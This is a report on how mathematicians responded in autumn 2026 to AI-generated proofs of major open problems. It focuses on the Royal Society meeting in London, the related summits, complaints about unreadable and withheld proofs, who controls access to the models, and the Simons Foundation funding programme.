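By 6 October, the Royal Society had been under pressure from its own members for almost three weeks. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* reported that 42 fellows and foreign members wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, on 16 September about their "extreme concern" at the pace of AI development. The number of signatories later rose to almost 200.

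The signatories wrote that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were working at the level of the best human mathematicians in many parts of the subject and might soon surpass them. From this they inferred that the models were probably about as strong in other technical fields, including cybersecurity and the development of biological and chemical agents. They therefore took seriously the warnings from former employees of AI companies about human extinction, and they wanted the Society to tell the government and the media that the situation was an emergency.

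As Times Higher Education describes it, the letter did not ask for a conference on the future of mathematics, and most of the October programme was about other matters. The letter could still have made a meeting easier to arrange, because the Society's leaders already knew that many fellows wanted it to act. It came eight days after the Navier–Stokes announcement and five days after the Fields medallists' open letter.

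By then, younger mathematicians were worried too. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, by three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before 6 October.

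Worried people may have been more likely to reply, in which case 70% is too high for young mathematicians in general. The timing is more useful than the exact percentage, because the October release cannot explain answers people gave before it. The couple of months in question included the August results and Navier–Stokes. The London meeting discussed early-career researchers, and the organisers would have had good reason to include that topic even without the October release.

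The table shows how long before the meeting each of the main events took place.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | OpenAI announces its Navier–Stokes proof | 51 |
| 11 September | Fields medallists publish their open letter | 48 |
| 16 September | Fellows write to the president of the Royal Society | 43 |
| 21 September | OpenAI says its model has solved more than 100 other open problems | 38 |
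| 6 October | OpenAI publishes the October release | 23 |
| 22 October | Harvard's summit on mathematical research begins | 7 |
| 26 October | OpenAI announces three more results | 3 |

After the announcement of 21 September, mathematicians knew that OpenAI had a large number of solutions and was discussing how to release them. Even if Green and Keating began planning the meeting at the end of September, before the release, they might have done so because they expected it.

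### The results of 26 October

OpenAI made its next announcement on the Monday before the Thursday meeting. That was far too late to have prompted a gathering of 300 people, but it gave them something new to discuss. Infobae reports that OpenAI presented the three results as "raw research data" and asked outside specialists to form independent groups to check them.

The first result proves the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, while the October release had dealt with four dimensions. A Kakeya set has room for a needle pointing in every direction. Such sets can have zero area or volume, but the conjecture is that they always have the full dimension of the space they are in. Mathematicians had proved it in up to three dimensions before OpenAI's work, according to Hindustan Times. Hong Wang of New York University had won a Fields Medal in July, partly for work on the three-dimensional problem.

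Infobae instead describes this result as the proof of a conjecture about waves that had been open since 1991. Both descriptions are probably right, because Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture that year, and mathematicians already knew that it would imply the Kakeya conjecture. Sogge's conjecture limits how strongly waves can concentrate when their size is averaged over time. A wave can be built from narrow beams travelling in different directions, so a limit on the waves also limits how tightly thin tubes pointing in different directions can overlap.

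The second result disproves the exponential time hypothesis, as does Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm. If an algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes 2^(cn) steps for some fixed positive c, doubling n squares the number of steps. The hypothesis was that c could not be made arbitrarily close to zero, but OpenAI's algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps for any positive c once n is large enough. Infobae says that hundreds of papers in theoretical computer science rely on the hypothesis and that disproving it comes close to solving a Millennium Prize problem. That problem must be P versus NP, the question of whether puzzles like 3-SAT have algorithms whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. P versus NP remains open, because an algorithm can be much faster than exponential and still far slower than any fixed power of n.

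The third result is a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). Physicists already calculated with the theory successfully, but nobody had proved that it was consistent. The Millennium Prize problem also requires a proof of the "mass gap", meaning that the theory has a smallest possible particle mass above zero, which remains unproved.

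OpenAI published the model's output for the first two results but withheld the Yang–Mills proof, so nobody at the Royal Society meeting three days later could assess it without private access. Early the following week Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, complained in *OpenAI Conference at KITP* that there was still no information about what the model had proved or how. The committee studying the proof accepted it in November. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports the committee's complaint that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof depends on.

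Woit was also suspicious of the timing. A conference on AI and physics at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in California had ended on Friday 23 October, and all six of its organisers were working for OpenAI, one as an employee and five as visiting scientists. Woit presumed that they knew about the Yang–Mills result and kept quiet so that OpenAI could make a bigger impression on the Monday. The announcement has no similar connection to the Royal Society. If OpenAI did choose the date with an event in mind, that event could as easily have been the California conference as the London meeting.

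### The Harvard summit

Other institutions held similar meetings that autumn. A week before the London meeting, on 22 and 23 October, Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. The center's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) says they came to "help navigate this period of rapid change". The center had already held a summit on doctoral education in mathematics and AI in September, before the release.

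The Harvard meetings show that concern about AI was enough to bring mathematicians together without the release, but not that the London meeting would have taken place on the same date or attracted 300 people. A summit of 32 people is easier to arrange than a meeting of 300, and the September summit dealt only with doctoral training.

Participants in the October summit divided into five working groups, on the evaluation and publication of research, coordinated action, open-source tools, formalisation, and collaboration with AI companies. They agreed on ten main recommendations, whereas the London meeting produced only a summary of views.

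Several of the Harvard recommendations address problems the October release created for individual researchers. Mathematicians have traditionally given most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first. The Harvard group wants them to move away from this, especially when an AI tool can produce the argument with little work. It would give credit for independent proofs and partial progress even if an AI has produced overlapping results, and would count rewriting an AI's proof in readable form as a real contribution. During the transition, it suggests, departments could let job applicants leave future plans out of their research statements. A model might solve an applicant's proposed problem before the interview.

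The group also favours lasting partnerships with AI companies, provided that mathematicians guide them. It disagrees with the Association for Human Mathematics on this, but both think mathematicians should still be able to contribute without using AI.

The Simons Center at Stony Brook University, in New York State, held its own day on mathematics, physics and AI on 30 October. Woit approves of it because OpenAI had not organised it and anyone could watch the videos. Mathematicians gathered to discuss AI at Harvard, in London and at Stony Brook within nine days.

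### Which explanation fits the dates

The Society's introduction doesn't give the date on which Green and Keating decided to hold the meeting, which would be the best evidence. As senior professors, one of them a vice-president of the host institution, they could have organised the one-day meeting entirely after the release. OpenAI published the manuscripts late in the evening of 6 October, London time, which left 22 full days before the meeting. In September, AGMAI had needed only 18 days to go from the medallists' letter to published recommendations, including a survey.

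If the organisers had planned the meeting months earlier, before the Navier–Stokes result, the Guardian would have had little reason to call it hasty, and Plus Maths could not have described it as a response to recent events. It is harder to rule out that planning began in September, because by the middle of that month OpenAI had solved a Millennium problem, the Fields medallists had protested and the Society's fellows had declared an emergency. If planning did begin then, the October release would have become the main subject of a meeting already being planned, and perhaps drawn a larger audience to it.

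The best explanation is that the release was the last and largest of several causes. It accounts for the haste and Keating's memory of too many papers in too many fields, and it agrees with both publications that describe more than one event. The Observer is right that the release was important but leaves out Navier–Stokes and the alarm that followed it. An invitation dated before 21 September would overturn this conclusion, because before that date OpenAI had not told anyone outside the company how many problems its model had solved. One dated between then and 6 October would not show whether the organisers were responding to Navier–Stokes or preparing for the release.

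## How did those at the meeting react to the results?

Ben Green opened the Royal Society meeting by saying that there was "the potential for a golden age of mathematics" but that "much of what we value is under threat", Plus Maths reported. Most of the mathematicians whose reactions the press reported admired the theorems. They complained about how AI companies had presented the results and about who could use the models that produced them.

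Press accounts mix remarks from the lecture hall with interviews from before and after the meeting, and the table separates them. Only Green's and Buzzard's remarks definitely come from the stage. The Observer's article about the meeting quoted several mathematicians, but Infobae's version doesn't say whether they spoke in the hall or to the reporter. The Guardian's article came out about a month after the meeting, in the week after the Riemann announcement. Of the people quoted, the ot.gr and VietNamNet versions identify only Keating as having attended.

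| Speaker | Position | Source of the remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Green | Oxford, co-organiser | Opening words at the meeting |
| Kevin Buzzard | Imperial College London | Talk at the meeting |
| Jonathan Keating | Oxford, co-organiser | The Observer's article on the meeting; the Guardian in late November |
| Martin Bridson | President of the Clay Mathematics Institute | The Observer's article on the meeting |
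| Ana Caraiani | Imperial College London | The Observer's article on the meeting |
| Martin Hairer | Fields medallist, member of AGMAI | The Observer's article on the meeting |
| Terence Tao | University of California, Los Angeles | The Observer, a month earlier |
| Bryna Kra | Northwestern University, former president of the American Mathematical Society | The Guardian in late November |
| Nestor Guillen | New York University | The Guardian in late November |

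### Excitement, with a condition

Hindustan Times reported plenty of excitement at the meeting about AI's progress, mixed with nostalgia for "the good old days of early 2026", when people still led all of mathematics. Those days were very recent, as OpenAI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture only five months earlier. The article doesn't name anyone who was excited, so it is better evidence of the general mood than of any particular mathematician's view.

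Keating also said that AI could bring a golden age, but only if the companies set out their results in full and don't hide them. According to Infobae, he said mathematicians could not otherwise check the results and learn from them.

The October release did more to help mathematicians check the results than learn from them. To check a theorem, a mathematician needs a complete proof, and OpenAI published a manuscript for every result. To learn from it, a mathematician would also like to know why the model chose its approach, what it tried first and whose ideas it used, but OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 result families.

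Keating wondered whether mathematics would become more like particle physics, in which hundreds of researchers work together to understand results, ot.gr reports. Nine mathematicians wrote the companion paper that explained the unit distance proof. At nine people per family, explaining all 372 families would take 3,348 people. Many of the October results don't deserve that much attention, and one person could work on several, but even a tenth of that number would be a very large collaboration for mathematics.

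Kra said mathematicians wake up each day wondering what an AI has solved now. By then, Anthropic had added the Riemann hypothesis to the list of problems solved by AI, so she was reacting to more results than the London audience had known about.

### Papers that few people can follow

Many of those at the meeting complained that AI companies had flooded the field with papers that Hindustan Times called "almost impenetrable to human minds". Kra told the Guardian that the AI proofs she had examined were inelegant and obscured their ideas. She blamed companies for training the models to find answers rather than to help people understand them. Mathematicians often spend months polishing a proof until its central idea is clear. Kra thinks people now have to do this for the AI's proofs, because they want to know why a theorem is true, not just that it is.

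Training can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's Astra model explained part of the Unique Games manuscript when Dana Moshkovitz asked it to. OpenAI has responded to complaints about the writing by calling the manuscripts raw research data and promising better presentation in future releases.

Guillen took a more generous view of the proofs. He compared them to new substances that scientists are rushing to understand, according to ot.gr. Chemists expect to analyse an unknown compound, and finding out what it does is worthwhile research. The comparison fits the matrix multiplication theorem well, since mathematicians rewrote and extended the proof within weeks. But a chemist would also ask how the compound was made, and OpenAI has not released that information for most of the October results.

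Guillen was much harsher about the companies, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were doing enormous damage to professions by extracting value from people's talent and work. He suspects them of deliberately promoting the idea that AI will replace people because doing so raises their market value. He fears that mathematicians will leave the field just when society needs their skills to keep AI understandable and under control.

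The suspicion about motives is hard to test, and the companies don't mention replacement in their public statements about mathematics. In October Anthropic wrote that it wanted to support mathematicians as they "define the future of their field", and OpenAI wrote of "deeper human understanding", according to NDTV. Those statements don't refute Guillen, since a company could tell investors something else. His worry about people leaving doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Most of the early-career mathematicians who answered the survey at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already thought they were less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

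Unreadable proofs also make it harder to decide whom to hire. Proving a theorem used to be good evidence that a mathematician understood the subject. Now, as VietNamNet points out, someone can publish a theorem without knowing how it came about or what it means, so universities will have to judge candidates differently. One remedy is to ask candidates to explain a proof, whether a person or an AI found it.

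### Results that the companies kept back

The audience in London also objected to secrecy. The latest example was the Yang–Mills proof, which OpenAI had announced three days earlier but had not published. According to Hindustan Times, mathematicians said withholding details makes needless errors more likely and could create an illusion of progress. They also felt the companies were not keeping their promises to be more open.

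The October manuscripts offer some support for the point about errors, because OpenAI's own review missed mistakes that outsiders could find only after the files were public. The illusion of progress is harder to demonstrate. It could arise if researchers heard that a problem was solved and abandoned it before anyone outside the company could read or use the solution. If the proof later turned out to be wrong, they would have given up the problem without good reason.

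The committee of physicists wanted to be sure of the Yang–Mills proof before OpenAI published it. That was a fair reason to delay publication, especially as mathematicians had spent two months complaining about hurried releases, but it did little to justify announcing the result in the meantime. OpenAI could have waited for the committee's verdict, then announced the result and published the proof together.

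### "Only one part of the job"

Buzzard raised a different problem in his talk, arguing that the AI companies are doing only one part of the job. Hindustan Times connects his remark with the mismatch that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge had found between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. Even when Lean accepts a proof, people still need to know whether the argument they are reading is the one Lean checked.

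Mathematicians who formalise long proofs often write a "blueprint", a detailed version of the argument that links each definition and lemma to the corresponding Lean code. This shows which printed statements have a verified counterpart. With such links, a reader of the Navier–Stokes paper could have spotted the two estimates that differ. The links don't guarantee a match, because a person still has to compare the text with the code, but they make the comparison much quicker.

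OpenAI replied to the Cambridge study that its models might have found two distinct proofs. Even if they did, Buzzard's criticism stands, because few people can read the proof that a computer has checked, and the readable proof has not been checked that way.

The company also says it will keep adding formalisations to the October release, according to Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026). This would remove most doubts about whether the many theorems that had no Lean proof are true. But a new formalisation could differ from its manuscript in the same way the Navier–Stokes one did, so someone would still need to compare them.

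The criticism also applied to Anthropic, and more clearly after the meeting. Anthropic avoided a mismatch between paper and code for the Riemann hypothesis by not publishing a full paper, so mathematicians still have to extract a readable argument from the code.

### Who decides who can use the models

Bridson's institute awards the Millennium Prizes, so he had a particular interest in two of the autumn's results. According to Infobae, he said in The Observer's article that he fears companies will eventually hoard mathematical knowledge behind paywalls, until people can understand research only by paying for a chatbot.

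Anyone can download and republish the manuscripts from the October release, so it is not an example of such hoarding. But even Moshkovitz, an expert, asked an OpenAI model for help with the Unique Games paper, which is closer to what Bridson fears. If manuscripts remain that hard to follow, a free paper may be of little use to a mathematician without access to a good model.

Bridson accepted that intellectual property deserves protection and that some secrets are legitimate, such as a technique that could break the encryption protecting online commerce. But he called it deeply objectionable for private bodies to own fundamental knowledge. Legitimate secrets and fundamental knowledge can be hard to separate. Anthropic's 3SUM algorithm, which belongs to basic computer science, came out of work on cryptography, and a company that kept everything related to encryption secret might have kept the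 algorithm secret too.

He also asked why AI companies should decide who gets to use their tools, and by what criteria. He contrasted them with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where a research board advised by scientific committees decides who can use the Large Hadron Collider. Bridson was interested in how particle physicists share a scarce machine, whereas Keating had in mind how they organise themselves.

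Governments pay for CERN and can insist on such a board, whereas the companies paid for their own models. That is a good argument for letting the companies choose their customers, but it is weaker when a company is already using a model to solve other people's research problems. OpenAI used its internal model on about 4,000 problems and chose when to release the answers, so mathematicians had no say even though the release affected their work. OpenAI has said only that it is working to release that model responsibly, and has given no date.

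Researchers could avoid depending on the companies by using open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A university could keep a copy permanently, so no company could withdraw it, and other researchers could repeat an experiment with exactly the same version. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that for the October release.

Hairer doesn't think open models are an adequate substitute, because they can't compete with the most advanced ones. He called this a huge problem for mathematicians, since two American companies would control one of their main research tools. Outsiders had reportedly already solved some of the October problems, but they used public models from the same two companies, so this doesn't contradict him. There are probably more than two such companies, since Google DeepMind also works on research mathematics, but a third large American company would do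 little to address his concern.

Tao had raised a related concern with The Observer a month earlier, when he objected to Anthropic choosing who writes up its models' solutions. Mathematicians without access to the best models depend on the companies for new results, and may also depend on them for the chance to explain those results.

### What the Simons Foundation fund pays for

Two weeks before the meeting, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million programme. The foundation chooses which researchers to support, so this is the closest the companies have come to letting someone else decide.

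The two companies' own statements, which NDTV reproduces, show that the programme covers both workshops and access to their models, but that they count their contributions differently. Infobae describes the contributions as a way to give some researchers that access, while other reports emphasise the workshops.

| Organisation | Commitment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 million | Workshops, conferences and special programmes. Access to models and computing appears to be extra. |
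| Anthropic | $5 million | Funding for workshops, conferences and lectures, with computing and access to Claude included in the $5 million. |
| Simons Foundation | Presumably the other $5 million | The foundation manages and awards the funding for the whole programme. |

Exame reports that the three organisations jointly committed $15 million in "funding and resources". The companies account for $10 million of it, which implies that the foundation's share is $5 million.

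The difference between the two companies' contributions matters because a grant can pay a young mathematician to spend a year on one difficult proof, while free use of Claude can't pay anyone's salary. Access also probably costs Anthropic less than a customer would pay for the same usage. Without knowing how Anthropic divides its $5 million between money and access, nobody can say how much of the $15 million is available for people's time.

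OpenAI says its contribution should help mathematicians "examine, understand, and build on" AI results, including those it had just published. The fund is therefore OpenAI's most substantial response to complaints about unreadable papers. The programme also covers learning to use AI tools and developing shared standards for them, so only part of the money will go towards explaining the October manuscripts.

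Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presents the pledge as a response to the criticism. The criticism may well have influenced the timing or the amount, but OpenAI had already promised workshops on the day of the release. Nine days is also a short time for three organisations to agree on a $15 million programme from scratch, so they had probably started talking before the release.

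David Spergel, the foundation's president, said that mathematicians should lead discussions about how to evaluate and use AI tools, "not any single company or institution". Putting the foundation in charge of the awards partly achieves this, but doesn't give mathematicians control over which models the companies supply. OpenAI promises supported researchers access to "our models", without saying whether that includes the internal model that produced the October results. If it doesn't, the researchers can study the proofs but can't test OpenAI's claim that most of them came from a single prompt.

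Another limit, Caraiani said, is that no institution in Romania, where she was born, can apply to use the models, and that most countries are in the same position. Infobae reports her remark directly after describing the fund but doesn't say which rule excludes these institutions. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't mention eligibility by country in the posts announcing their contributions, and neither company seems to have answered her.

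Caraiani's objection is about fairness between countries. She was hardly asking for access for herself, since she belongs to the Association for Human Mathematics, which rejects work with commercial AI companies. Mathematicians in Bucharest can read the October manuscripts as easily as anyone in London, and can presumably pay for the public models, but they can't compete for the same support in studying the results. Mathematics used to be one of the cheapest sciences to do in a poorer country. It will be less so if serious work requires expensive models and only institutions in some countries can apply for help with the cost.

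### What came out of the meeting

Plus Maths wrote that mathematicians had met to "decide on their response to the AI revolution in mathematics", but they announced no common decision. According to Infobae, The Observer reported no joint statement and no date for further talks with the companies, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a collective request to answer.

A joint statement would have been difficult to write. Hairer advises AI companies through AGMAI, while Caraiani's association wants mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Both object to the companies' control over access, but they disagree about whether to help the companies behave better. The more than 300 people in the hall probably held many other positions.

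Funding to study the results was already planned before the meeting. The Simons Foundation's *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026), a call for applications published on 19 October, is probably part of the $15 million programme, since the foundation had promised an open call on the same subject four days earlier. It invited applications for 2027 and gave institutes about six weeks to apply, until noon on 1 December.
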